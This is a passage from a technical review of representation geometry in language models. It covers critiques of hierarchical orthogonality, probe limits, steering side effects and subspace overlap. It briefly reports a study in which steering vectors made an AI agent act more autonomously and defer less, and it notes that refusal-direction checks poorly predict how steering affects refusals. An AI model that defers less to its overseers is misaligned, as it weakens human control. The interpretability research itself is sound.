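In the post, the category vectors are sums, with blegg = a + b + c. The dot product of blegg with lant is 1, but the squared length of blegg is 3, so blegg · (lant − blegg) is −2 and the cosine is −0.82. The parent–child relation therefore fails, although the post lists it among those that hold. The other two relations are unaffected, because blegg is orthogonal to lant − nant at any length, and so is blegg − rube.

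The slip is easy to fix by using the average instead of the sum, as Park and colleagues' definition requires. Their vector v must satisfy v·g(y) = |v|² for every member y of the category. Both sides equal 1/3 for the average, but for the sum the left side is 1 and the right side is 3. The example supports the objection once each vector has the length the theory requires.

It also shows that siblings can be orthogonal to each other while the parent–child relation holds. The vectors for "lant" and "nant" share the component blegg, but their refinements point partly in opposite directions, which cancels the overlap. The right angles in the parent–child relation do not imply that siblings overlap, so any overlap in a real model is a separate finding.

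### Independent vectors fail the test

The explanation that almost everything is orthogonal in high dimensions is incomplete, because the parent–child relation involves a difference that contains the parent. Let p and c be independent vectors of equal length, so that p·c is close to zero. Then

p·(c − p) = p·c − |p|² ≈ −|p|²

and since c − p is √2 times as long as p, the cosine is about −0.71, an angle of 135 degrees. More generally, if two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of ρ, the cosine between p and c − p is −√((1 − ρ)/2).

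Independent vectors of equal length give a cosine of −0.5 for successive steps down a hierarchy. Both values are very far from zero for a 2,048-dimensional space. Independent vectors do approximately satisfy the two relations that involve only differences between siblings, so those relations are weak evidence even where they hold well.

Park used the same point to answer the critics' example of emotions. The critics had labelled one plot as showing that "sadness" is orthogonal to "sadness − joy", but they drew it in the plane of "sadness" and "emotion", without estimating a vector for "joy". When Park estimated the vectors for "sadness" and "joy" from their word lists, the cosine between them was 0.2246. The cosine between "sadness" and "sadness − joy" was 0.6818, which is an angle of 47 degrees. The theory also doesn't predict a right angle for this pair, since joy is not a kind of sadness.

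The critics had also objected that opposites such as joy and sadness ought to have a negative cosine. They would if the vectors represented positions on a single scale of mood, but they need not if the vectors represent separate attributes of words, because some contexts make both joyful and sad words more likely. Park's figures therefore remove a supposed counterexample, but they do not explain why the nonsense hierarchies work.

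### Set inclusion and the split samples

After the criticism, Park and colleagues added controls that isolate the cause. One replaced each concept's parent with a random concept. Another shuffled the vectors among the tokens but kept the WordNet lists. They ran both controls with all the words, and again with 70% of the words chosen separately for each concept:

| Vectors and parents | Cosine of parent and child − parent, all words | Same, separate 70% samples |
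|---|---|---|
| Gemma's vectors, WordNet parents | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Gemma's vectors, random parents | Far from 0 | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, WordNet parents | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

The relation fails with random parents, as it should for nearly independent vectors. It holds with shuffled vectors and all the words, which confirms that meaningless hierarchies can produce it. It results from set inclusion, since every word on the child's list is also on the parent's.

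Park and colleagues derive this for lists of any size. Suppose the child has A words, the parent has the same A words plus B others, and all the token vectors are orthogonal with squared length d. The parent's average then has a squared length of d/(A + B). Only the A shared words contribute to the dot product of the two averages, each adding d/(A(A + B)), so the total is also d/(A + B). The dot product therefore equals the parent's squared length, which is the parent–child relation.

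Taking separate samples breaks this equality. If each list keeps a random 70% of its words, about 70% of the words in the child's sample are also in the parent's. For orthogonal tokens, the dot product of the two averages then falls to about 70% of the parent's squared length, so p·(c − p) is about −0.3|p|² instead of zero. The cosine is about −0.24 for a child with half the parent's words and −0.19 for a child with a third of them, which explains the value of about −0.2 for shuffled vectors. The split therefore weakens the effect of set inclusion but does not eliminate it, since the cosine for the child with half the parent's words would be −0.58 if the two samples shared no words.

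The cosines for Gemma's real vectors stayed near zero despite the split. Park and colleagues conclude that the right angles reflect the semantic hierarchy and not just set inclusion. The control rules out the word lists alone as the cause, but a simpler explanation for the difference between real and shuffled vectors is that the words in a real category resemble each other.

Suppose that "animal" has 100 words, that any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.1, and that a random half of them serves as the "child". Estimating the parent and child vectors from separate 70% samples gives an expected cosine of about −0.08 between the parent's vector and the difference between child and parent, compared with −0.24 when the words are unrelated. The cosine is closer to zero because the component the words share makes the parent's vector longer but cancels in the difference. Larger categories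 or stronger similarity would bring it closer still. A random half of the animal words would therefore come close to passing the test, although it corresponds to no concept.

Averaging also pulls the results towards zero in another way. If the children divide the parent's words among them, the parent's average is the average of the children's averages, weighted by the number of words in each child. The weighted differences child − parent therefore add up to zero, and so do their dot products with the parent. An individual child's dot product can still be nonzero, but the other children's must offset it. This holds for any vectors and any inner product. It applies only approximately to Park and colleagues' estimator, which is not a plain average and differs more from one when the variance is uneven. That may be partly why the relation failed without whitening.

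The critics have therefore shown that the plots, the polytopes and the right angles computed from complete word lists can arise without learned structure. Park and colleagues have shown that words in the same WordNet category share a component in Gemma's vectors, and that held-out words share it too. They also found that the vectors for sibling categories such as "bird" and "mammal" overlap noticeably in Gemma but are nearly orthogonal after shuffling. Siblings mostly contain different words, so set inclusion cannot produce this overlap. Neither result shows that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is closer to a right angle with "animal" than the step to an arbitrary group of animals would be. Comparing real child categories with random subsets of the same parent, using no words in common, would test this directly.

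### A model built only from word counts

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) explains where the shared components could come from. It starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. For example, "tree" and "plant" occur together more often than "tree" and "organism".

They measure this with

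M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. M is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. In English Wikipedia, its average fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy. The fitted curve is 1.967 exp(−1.235 × distance), which gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 at one step, 0.17 at two and 0.05 at three.

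Under a simplified account of how Word2Vec learns, the dot products between its word vectors approximate the entries of M. Nava and Wyart derive the resulting geometry for a symmetric tree in which every general concept has two children. They assume that the entry of M for two concepts depends only on their distance in the tree and decreases with it. Swapping the two branches below any general concept then leaves all the distances unchanged, so the main directions of variation must follow the tree's branching. Along the leading direction, concepts differ only by their depth in the tree. Among the directions that separate branches, those for broad divisions come before those for finer ones. In a tree of organisms, the first of these separates animals from plants. Of the next two, one separates birds from fish and the other separates flowers from trees.

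They tested this on thousands of 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. In both the Word2Vec-style vectors and Gemma's unembedding vectors, the leading directions matched the predictions much better than when the vectors were shuffled, even only within each tree. The match did not depend on whitening. A much weaker match also appeared in the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model.

Nava and Wyart then repeated the parent–child test on artificial word vectors built from the fitted curve alone. They used the same estimator as Park and colleagues and, like them, drew separate 70% samples. The cosines between the parent vectors and the child − parent differences again clustered near zero, while random parents gave values far from zero. The artificial vectors gave a wider spread than Gemma's, and the right angles were only approximate even in theory.

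This model has no contexts to steer and does not require that adding "animal" leave mammals and birds equally likely. The right angles therefore do not show whether a language model learned a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. Nava and Wyart derive their predictions for Word2Vec, not for the training of transformers, and they excluded ambiguous words. They think the geometry is real and may help the model, but that it arises from word statistics rather than because it is useful.

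### When the parent's examples do not include the child's

The WordNet tests all concern the vectors of single tokens. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to the internal layers of vision and language models. It represented each concept by the average of its members' whitened activations. Across layers and WordNet pairs, the cosine between parent and child averaged 0.72, and the cosine between the parent and the difference vector (child − parent) averaged 0.00. With a random concept in place of the parent, these averages were 0.00 and −0.71.

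Shang and colleagues take the second pair of figures as evidence that the right angles are not generic. But −0.71 is the value for independent vectors of equal length, so the control rules out only the possibility that any two concepts would produce right angles. If a parent's members include those of its children, averaging alone would bring the mean cosine close to zero. In the four models for which the paper shows individual pairs, the cosines were spread symmetrically around zero, which averaging would also tend to produce.

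Mathematical concepts allow a test without nested word lists. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, studied 32 mathematical structures whose definitions nest exactly, as every group is a monoid. A language model wrote a separate collection of up to 90 short texts about each structure, so the collection for "monoid" did not contain the one for "group". Gangloff applied Park and colleagues' estimator to the activations of two reasoning models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

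The cosine between a parent and child − parent was −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 for unrelated concepts. For vectors of equal length, the parent–child values imply a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between parents and children. The parent–child relation therefore failed almost as badly as it does for independent vectors. Noise may have contributed, since a few dozen texts give a poor estimate of a direction in thousands of dimensions.

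Simple differences of means, which are less sensitive to this noise, came closer, with a dot product of parent and child between 72% and 85% of the value that the right angle requires. However, Gangloff found that the overlap depended on how far apart two concepts were, not on which one included the other. At three or more steps apart, a concept overlapped no more reliably with its ancestors than with unrelated concepts at the same distance. Word counts from the texts gave the same result.

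This fits Nava and Wyart's account, in which word statistics depend on distance, which is the same in both directions. The parent–child relation is asymmetric because it requires the parent's vector to be shorter than the child's. In the WordNet tests, the word lists can produce this difference in length, since averaging over a longer and more varied list usually gives a shorter vector. Gangloff's separate collections of texts do not produce it.

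Both models nevertheless represented which objects belong to which structures, even though the vectors for the structures did not have the predicted right angles. Gangloff trained a probe to distinguish true statements, such as "ℤ is a group", from false ones, then tested it on structures that were not in its training data. The hard cases were objects that belong to a structure's parent but not to the structure itself, such as a non-commutative group offered as an example of a commutative one. Given one true statement and one of these false ones, the probe ranked the true one higher about 85% of the time in the smaller model and 98% in the larger.

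## Whether orthogonal features are independent features

Features with orthogonal representation vectors cannot necessarily be read or changed separately, because the angle between the vectors does not determine how often the features occur together or how later layers respond to them. Researchers care about orthogonality mainly because they hope it allows this separation.

### Three kinds of independence

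Two features with representation vectors a₁ and a₂ and values z₁ and z₂ can be independent in three ways:

- Geometric orthogonality: the dot product of a₁ and a₂ is zero.
- Statistical independence: knowing z₁ for a text gives no information about z₂. This is stricter than zero correlation. If z₁ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and z₂ is its square, the two are uncorrelated, but z₁ determines z₂ completely.
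- Independence under intervention: adding a₁ to the activation changes the behaviour connected with feature 1 but not the behaviour connected with feature 2, and the same holds with the features exchanged.

Each of these can hold without the others. Suppose feature 1 is "about cats" and feature 2 is "cheerful". Suppose also that later layers use the reading p₁·h to set how much of the output is about cats, and p₂·h to set how cheerful it is, where h is the activation. Adding a₁ to h then changes the cheerfulness of the output by p₂·a₁.

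| What holds | a₁ | a₂ | p₁ | p₂ | The features in texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only orthogonality | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Usually occur together |
| Only statistical independence | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | Occur independently |
| Only independence under intervention | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, −0.75) | (0, 1.25) | Usually occur together |

In the top row, the representation vectors are at right angles, but the model writes more cheerfully whenever the text is about cats, so adding a₁ raises cheerfulness by 1. In the middle row, adding a₁ raises cheerfulness by 0.6. In the bottom row, it has no effect on cheerfulness, although the vectors are only 53 degrees apart and the features are correlated.

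Features in trained models can also look separate without being separately controllable. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small language models. Most of the learned features predicted only one of the four concepts. But when they steered the feature most correlated with a concept, other concepts changed too. They divided the intended effect by the sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and types of autoencoder, so the side effects together usually exceeded the intended effect.

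Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that the features act on separate subspaces, and conclude that separate subspaces do not make features independent under intervention. The evidence that steering one feature affects others is stronger than the evidence that their subspaces are separate, because with any linear readout p·(a₁ + a₂) equals p·a₁ + p·a₂, whatever the angle between a₁ and a₂.

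### Whether high dimensions make concepts independent

Levin (2026), in *Epistemology of Generative AI*, argues that high-dimensional geometry makes almost all pairs of representations "semantically independent by default". Two random vectors in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and Levin holds that orthogonal vectors "share nothing". On this view, training only has to learn the connections between concepts and does not have to keep them apart.

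The geometry is correct, but features with orthogonal vectors can still be related in meaning. If we assign every English word a random vector with 768 coordinates, the vectors for "dog" and "puppy" will be nearly orthogonal, like those of any other pair, even though the words mean almost the same thing and occur in the same kinds of text. The word-analogy system built on fixed random vectors started with no similarity between the vectors of such words, and had to recover it from the contexts in which the words appear.

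Readings along orthogonal directions can also be strongly correlated. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations h, the covariance between the readings u·h and v·h is uᵀCv, which can be nonzero even when u and v are orthogonal (uᵀv = 0). In two dimensions, if each coordinate has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, the readings along (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a correlation of 0.9. Orthogonal directions are guaranteed to give uncorrelated readings only if the activations vary equally in every direction, which they don't in real models.

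Levin also claims that large overlaps are meaningful because they rarely occur by chance. This is more plausible, if the chance baseline accounts for the uneven spread of real vectors. A large cosine similarity is then evidence that two concepts are related, but a small one is much weaker evidence that they are unrelated, because related concepts can also have nearly orthogonal vectors.

Familiar concepts do not seem to be orthogonal by default. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, from the activations of language models, averaging the differences within ten pairs of antonyms for each axis. If the axes were orthogonal and equally long, any three directions would explain at most 9.4% of their variance. The top three directions explained more than 45% in a Llama model with 3 billion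 parameters and more than 33% in one with 70 billion. Axes with high cosine similarity also tended to be ones that people associate, according to a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words.

### Reading overlapping features without error

The bottom row of the table shows that linear probes can separate features that are not orthogonal. The probe vector b₁ = (1, −0.75) reads the cat feature without interference from cheerfulness, because b₁·a₂ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Likewise, b₂ = (0, 1.25) reads cheerfulness without interference from the cat feature, because b₂·a₁ = 0. Since b₁·a₁ and b₂·a₂ are both 1, the probes recover exactly z₁ and z₂ from any activation z₁a₁ + z₂a₂.

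These probes are more sensitive to noise than probes for orthogonal features. Both probe vectors have length 1.25, so if every coordinate of the activation contains independent noise with standard deviation s, the readings have noise of 1.25s. Readings of orthogonal features of length 1 would have noise of only s. For two representation vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity ρ, the shortest error-free probe vectors have length 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 for a cosine of 0.99. Other active features can also act as noise, so heavy overlap between two features makes both more vulnerable to interference from the rest.

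What matters for reading is that each probe vector be nearly orthogonal to the representation vectors of the other features. The representation vectors themselves can be almost parallel, as Garg and colleagues prove with a construction that works for any number of features. A version with two features in four dimensions is:

a₁ = (1, 0, 3, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1, 3, 0)

b₁ = (1, 0, 0, 3) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0, 3)

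The two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9 because they share a large component along the third axis. The two probe vectors have the same similarity because they share a component along the fourth axis. These shared components are orthogonal, so they contribute nothing to any reading. Each probe vector gives a reading of 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other, even though a feature's probe and representation vectors are 84 degrees apart. Garg and colleagues suggest that this may settle a common puzzle about sparse autoencoders, which learn two different vectors for every feature. Neither has to be the "true" one, since one can be used to write the feature and the other to read it.

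Probe vectors longer than 1 can read features independently even when the features' representation vectors are not orthogonal. Suppose the representation vectors have length 1, the readings are exact, and the probe vector b₁ has length L. Since b₁·a₁ = 1, the part of a₁ that lies along b₁ has length 1/L, and the rest has length √(1 − 1/L²). The vector a₂ is orthogonal to b₁, so it can overlap only with the rest. The cosine similarity between a₁ and a₂ is therefore at most √(1 − 1/L²), which is 0.6 for L = 1.25, the value in the two-dimensional example. At L = 1 the features must be orthogonal.

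Garg and colleagues prove a similar limit that allows for reading errors and for both kinds of vector to vary in length. With errors up to 0.01 and no vector longer than 1, two representation vectors can have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.15. If the vectors can be 10% longer, the limit rises to about 0.59. Accurate linear reading is therefore evidence of near-orthogonality only if researchers also know that the vectors are short.

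### How many dimensions linear reading needs

If a model has more features than dimensions, no set of probe vectors can read all of them exactly. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are enough to keep every reading error below a tolerance ε when at most k of m features are active, with values between −1 and 1. They prove that a number proportional to

k² log m

is sufficient for a fixed tolerance, and that the number must be at least proportional to

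(k²/log k) log(m/k)

The sufficient number of dimensions comes from using random vectors as both the representation vectors and the probe vectors. The error is below ε if the cosine similarities between different vectors are all below ε/k, and the number of dimensions needed for this grows with the square of k/ε.

The lower bound holds for any choice of vectors, including almost parallel ones. The proof uses the m × m table of readings bᵢ·aⱼ. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, but the table has rank at most d, the number of dimensions. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table like this must have a large off-diagonal entry if its rank is low. Garg and colleagues use the theorem to show that every sufficiently large group of features contains an interfering pair. With so many interfering pairs, some probe vector must respond to at least 2k other features by more than ε/k each. At least k of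 these responses have the same sign, so activating those k features together gives an error above ε.

A nonlinear method needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. It searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activation. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions this method needs, but roughly quadruples the dimensions linear reading needs. A single layer's ReLU does not remove this difference. Garg and colleagues show that reading the features still takes nearly k² dimensions even when each feature is either present or absent and the reading only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. The ReLU can still reduce the average error, as it did in the small networks trained to compress features.

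These are guarantees for every possible combination of active features, including the worst. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers a single combination, chosen without regard to the features' directions. If the directions are random, interference from different features partly cancels, and about k log m dimensions are enough for a high probability of success. The two proofs give these sufficient numbers for a million features, an error tolerance of 0.5 and no noise:

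| Features active together | Dimensions sufficient for every combination | Dimensions sufficient for 99% probability for one combination |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,530 | 765 |
| 10 | 22,100 | 1,530 |
| 20 | 88,400 | 3,060 |

Models with a few thousand dimensions could therefore read 20 active features reliably in most cases, though guaranteeing this in all cases would require far more dimensions than they have. Vompa also simulated 40,000 trials for each of many settings with up to 4,096 features. A normal approximation closely matched the observed failure rates when failures were rare.

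It is uncertain whether real texts resemble random combinations of features. A trained network can arrange features that often occur together so that their overlap does little harm or even helps. Unusual combinations lack this protection. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where a model must recognise Christmas without December, which usually appears with it.

### Orthogonal vectors with the same effect

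Orthogonality does not guarantee independence either. A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, found hundreds of mutually orthogonal vectors that all made the model write code. The experiment started with a vector that made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. Gradient descent then searched for a vector orthogonal to this one that produced similar activations at layer 16. Repeating the search, with each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones, gave 1,558 vectors before their lengths fell towards zero.

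For roughly the first 700 of these vectors, the model's next-token probabilities on the prompt tested were almost the same as with the original vector. The vectors produced code less reliably towards the 900th, and most of those after about the 1,030th did not produce code.

Orthogonal vectors can have the same effect if they share a component that later layers use. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if later layers respond only to the first coordinate, adding either one has the same effect. In four dimensions, four mutually orthogonal vectors can share the same first coordinate: (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1).

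The experimenter proposed two other explanations but found neither convincing. The first was that the model stores a common feature like coding in many orthogonal directions, so that it can use whichever interferes least with its other features, though it seems unlikely that this would take 800 copies. The second was that the vectors are artificial inputs unlike anything the model normally computes. Their unusual length supports this, but the fact that their effect carried over to other prompts counts against it. To help decide between the two, researchers could check whether the same directions are active when the model writes code without an added vector.

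Readers of the experiment suggested that the vectors share a component, which fits some of the evidence better. The squared cosines between one direction and any set of mutually orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1. If 800 vectors overlap equally with a single "code" direction, each can have a cosine of at most 1/√800, or 0.035, with it. The vectors would have to be long to have a sizeable component in that direction. Their lengths were about 20, compared with 7 for the original vector, and those tested at length 7 stopped working. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 in the code direction, and the original vector would have the same component with a cosine of only 0.1.

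But a single shared component cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, the average of 20 vectors would also produce code, because its component along the code direction equals the mean of theirs. It did not, and averages of the coding vectors worked only after being scaled back up to the length of the individual vectors. The model's response must therefore depend on more than one linear component, perhaps because later layers normalise the activation or respond to it nonlinearly.

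Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make a more general argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small changes, adding a steering vector v to an activation changes the output scores by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that maps changes in the activation to changes in the scores. If Jw = 0 for some vector w, then v and v + w have approximately the same effect, even if they point in very different directions. In tests on two models, adding a random vector orthogonal to a steering vector hardly changed how formal, polite or positive the text was, according to automatic classifiers.

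This is weak evidence that the added vectors had no effect. When Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the output scores directly, adding an orthogonal vector of the same length often changed them about as much as the steering vector had. In the smaller model, the formality vector moved the scores by 43.7, and the orthogonal vector moved them by a further 40.9. The added vectors evidently changed the output in ways that the classifiers did not measure. Venkatesh and Kurapath also used low variation in the activations to estimate which directions have no effect, but later layers can respond strongly to a direction even if the activations vary little along it.

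### Whether side effects grow with the cosine

If adding aᵢ changes the reading of feature j by bⱼ·aᵢ, the cosine similarity between aᵢ and aⱼ predicts side effects well only when bⱼ points roughly the same way as aⱼ. Some methods assume that bⱼ does. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) defines the damage from steering as the average squared change in the activation's alignment with the directions of other features. In the two-dimensional example, adding a₁ changes the alignment with a₂ by 0.6, which counts as damage under this definition even though the reading of feature 2 does not change.

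Kozlowski and Boutyline found that steering Llama and Qwen models along one axis had larger side effects on axes with a higher cosine similarity to it. For example, they steered the activations of a word such as "piano" towards "beautiful" and then measured whether the model was more likely to call the piano soft than hard. The side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but so was the intended effect, which means that the larger model was harder to steer in general. The overlap between axes may not be the only cause of the side effects, because people associate the same pairs of concepts. A model that has learned that beautiful things are often soft could infer softness from beauty even if the two axes were orthogonal.

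A side effect can go in the direction the cosine suggests but differ considerably in size. In *PERSONA* (2026), the steering vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60, but steering towards nervousness changed carelessness by only 18% as much as it changed nervousness.

The cosine was much less useful for predicting the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured in freely generated text. It explained at most 19% of the variation, in Qwen2.5-7B, and only 6% and 1% in the two Gemma models. Whitening the vectors helped in the Gemma models but not in Qwen. Cosine similarity with the refusal direction, a common safety check, was also a poor predictor of how steering would affect refusals.

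One reason is that many side effects had a common source. A single dimension, ranging from brief to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance in all the effects. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a similar result for five traits of an AI agent. All five steering vectors mainly made the model act more autonomously and defer less. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration had effect sizes of 1.29 on autonomy, but only 0.52 and 0.40 on the traits they were meant to change.

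Ong and colleagues got better predictions by treating the steered behaviour and the affected one differently. They fitted a linear map W from the layer where they added the steering vector to a later layer, using only text from the unsteered model. They then trained a probe vector r for each behaviour at the later layer, and predicted the effect of steering vector vᵢ on behaviour j as

rⱼ·(Wvᵢ)

The predictor is the product of one feature's probe vector and another's representation vector, which also determines interference in linear reading. Unlike the cosine, it can change when the two behaviours are swapped. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was between 0.27 and 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Among the strongest predicted effects, it gave the correct sign 68% to 78% of the time, while always guessing the more common sign was correct 50% to 58% of the time.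 Replacing the linear map's estimate with the actual change in the later layer's activations improved the predictions only slightly, so the remaining errors came more from the probes than from the map.

Making steering vectors orthogonal is therefore an unreliable way to prevent side effects. Ong and colleagues cite a study of personality traits in which doing so did not remove the interference, and *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that it made steering substantially weaker. Making the vectors orthogonal can also create side effects. In the two-dimensional example, adding a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) does not change the reading of feature 1. Removing the part of a₂ that overlaps with a₁ gives (0, 0.8), which is orthogonal to a₁, but adding this vector lowers the reading by 0.6.

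## Tests on subspaces chosen in advance

The orthogonal-subspaces claim is about groups of features, so angles between single directions cannot settle it. A more direct test is to choose two variables in advance, estimate a subspace for each, and measure how much the subspaces overlap. Researchers have done this for speech sounds, facts in a prompt, numbers of dots, and the hidden processes that generate synthetic text, but they have used very different standards for how much overlap to expect by chance.

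### Measuring overlap

Let A and B be two subspaces of k dimensions. Let the columns of the matrices U and V be orthonormal bases for them, which means vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. A common measure of overlap is the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which equals

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

where ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV. The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. For random subspaces it averages k/d if every direction is equally likely. As *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) shows, it is also the average share of squared length that the basis vectors of B lose when an analyst removes A from the activations.

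*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) used this measure on ten-dimensional subspaces for sentiment, political stance and depression in three language models. The overlap was 0.19 between sentiment and politics, 0.20 between politics and depression, and 0.34 between sentiment and depression. The study treats these values as low but reports no chance baseline. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, random ten-dimensional subspaces would overlap by only 0.002. However, two ten-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal have an overlap of 0.1, so a single shared direction could account for much of the excess over chance.

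The chance baseline k/d is so small that almost any pair of real subspaces exceeds it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimated a four-dimensional subspace for differences in persona in each of four domains (medicine, code, finance and sports). In 5,120 dimensions, the average overlap between domains was 0.51, about 657 times chance. But the overlap was 0.80 for differences in style and 0.46 for differences in topic, so an overlap hundreds of times chance was not specific to persona. In a test that randomly relabelled the subspaces, persona subspaces overlapped significantly more across domains than topic subspaces did, but not more than style subspaces.

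Two variables can also have subspaces that are orthogonal under one estimation method but overlap under another. For example, one method compared in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) uses the covariance between activations and a concept's values, which gives the span of the differences between average activations. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies these differences by the inverse of the covariance within each class, so it gives a subspace of probe vectors.

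### Features that need more than one dimension

Before comparing subspaces, researchers need to know when a feature requires one. A pair of unrelated one-dimensional features also spans a plane, but nothing is gained by calling the pair a single feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

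- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, one of which uses fewer dimensions. The breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed, is an example.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either. Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices to measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, or how much one part reveals about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of the feature's active values that fall in a narrow band around some line in the plane. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

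The candidates came from grouping the representation vectors of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and plotting what each group contributed to the activations. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in their natural order. Days and months did the same in Mistral 7B. The GPT-2 days group was among the most irreducible, with a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.48, the latter measured using a band that extended a tenth of the root-mean-square spread on each side.

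The mixture index is more useful for ranking groups than as an absolute measure. Seven tight, equally common clusters always have an index of at least 2/7, or about 0.29, because a line can be drawn through any two of them.

Engels and colleagues also propose that the subspaces of different irreducible features are nearly orthogonal, meaning that no vector in one has a cosine above a small tolerance with any vector in another. Their groups are not a test of this, because the grouping method separates vectors whose cosine similarity is below a threshold. The threshold also does not guarantee that the subspaces are nearly orthogonal. Suppose each of two groups consists of ten orthonormal vectors, and every cosine between the groups is 0.1. Each group's vectors sum to a vector with a squared length of 10, and the dot product of the two sums is 100 × 0.1 = 10. The two sums are therefore the same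 vector, so the subspaces share a direction even though no vector in one group has a cosine above 0.1 with any vector in the other.

A feature's shape does not determine how the model computes with it, either. Engels and colleagues found that changing the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes a given number of days after another. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B. They learned subspaces of up to 16 dimensions and replaced the part of an activation in each subspace with its value from another prompt, which changed the answer as predicted. For "six months after August", the model computed 6 + 8 = 14 with the mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, then converted 14 to February. When they transferred the part of the activation in the relevant subspace from "6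 + 8 =" to a question about months, the model answered "February". The circle of months was present where the prompt named the month, but at the final token the sum appeared at layer 18, several layers before they could reliably detect any circle there.

### Speech sounds in different positions

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, tested whether speech models keep neighbouring sounds distinct by storing the sound at each position in its own subspace. They took activations from the middle of each sound in recordings of English and 95 other languages. For each of eight properties, such as whether a consonant is voiced, they computed five differences of means, one each for the current sound, the two before it and the two after it.

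In the last layer of WavLM-Large, vectors for different positions had much lower cosine similarities than vectors for the same position. Across all layers of three models, the average absolute cosine was higher for pairs of vectors from the same position and class (vowel or consonant) than for all other pairs. Choi and colleagues did not compute principal angles or a chance baseline. Even without a baseline, the low cosines are good evidence that the model does not use one "voiced" vector for every position. If it did, the cosine between the vectors for "this sound is voiced" and "the previous sound is voiced" would be close to 1.

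These results are weaker evidence for orthogonal subspaces, because the labels alone can produce the contrast between positions. Suppose a third of vowels are high, a third are low and a third are in between, and the activations are pure noise. The "high" vector is the average of the high vowels minus the average of the rest, and the "low" vector is calculated the same way from the same recordings. These two vectors have an expected cosine of −0.5, while vectors for different positions have an expected cosine of about zero because their labels are nearly unrelated.

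The real vectors contain some signal, since adding and subtracting activations correctly predicted properties of the current sound and its immediate neighbours. The predictions almost always failed for sounds two positions away, where the vectors were also shortest and therefore most vulnerable to noise. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would show how much of the contrast remains.

### Facts addressed by order of mention

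Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied how language models find a fact stated earlier in the prompt. Each prompt listed four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat", and asked about one of them. Zhou took the activation at the last token of each prompt and subtracted the average over the four questions about the same list. Zhou then averaged the results over many lists, separately for questions about the first, second, third and fourth facts. The differences between these four averages span a three-dimensional subspace.

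In lists with new names and foods, this subspace contained much of the change in activation from one question to another:

| Model | Share of squared change inside the subspace | Best possible share for three dimensions | Random three-dimensional subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
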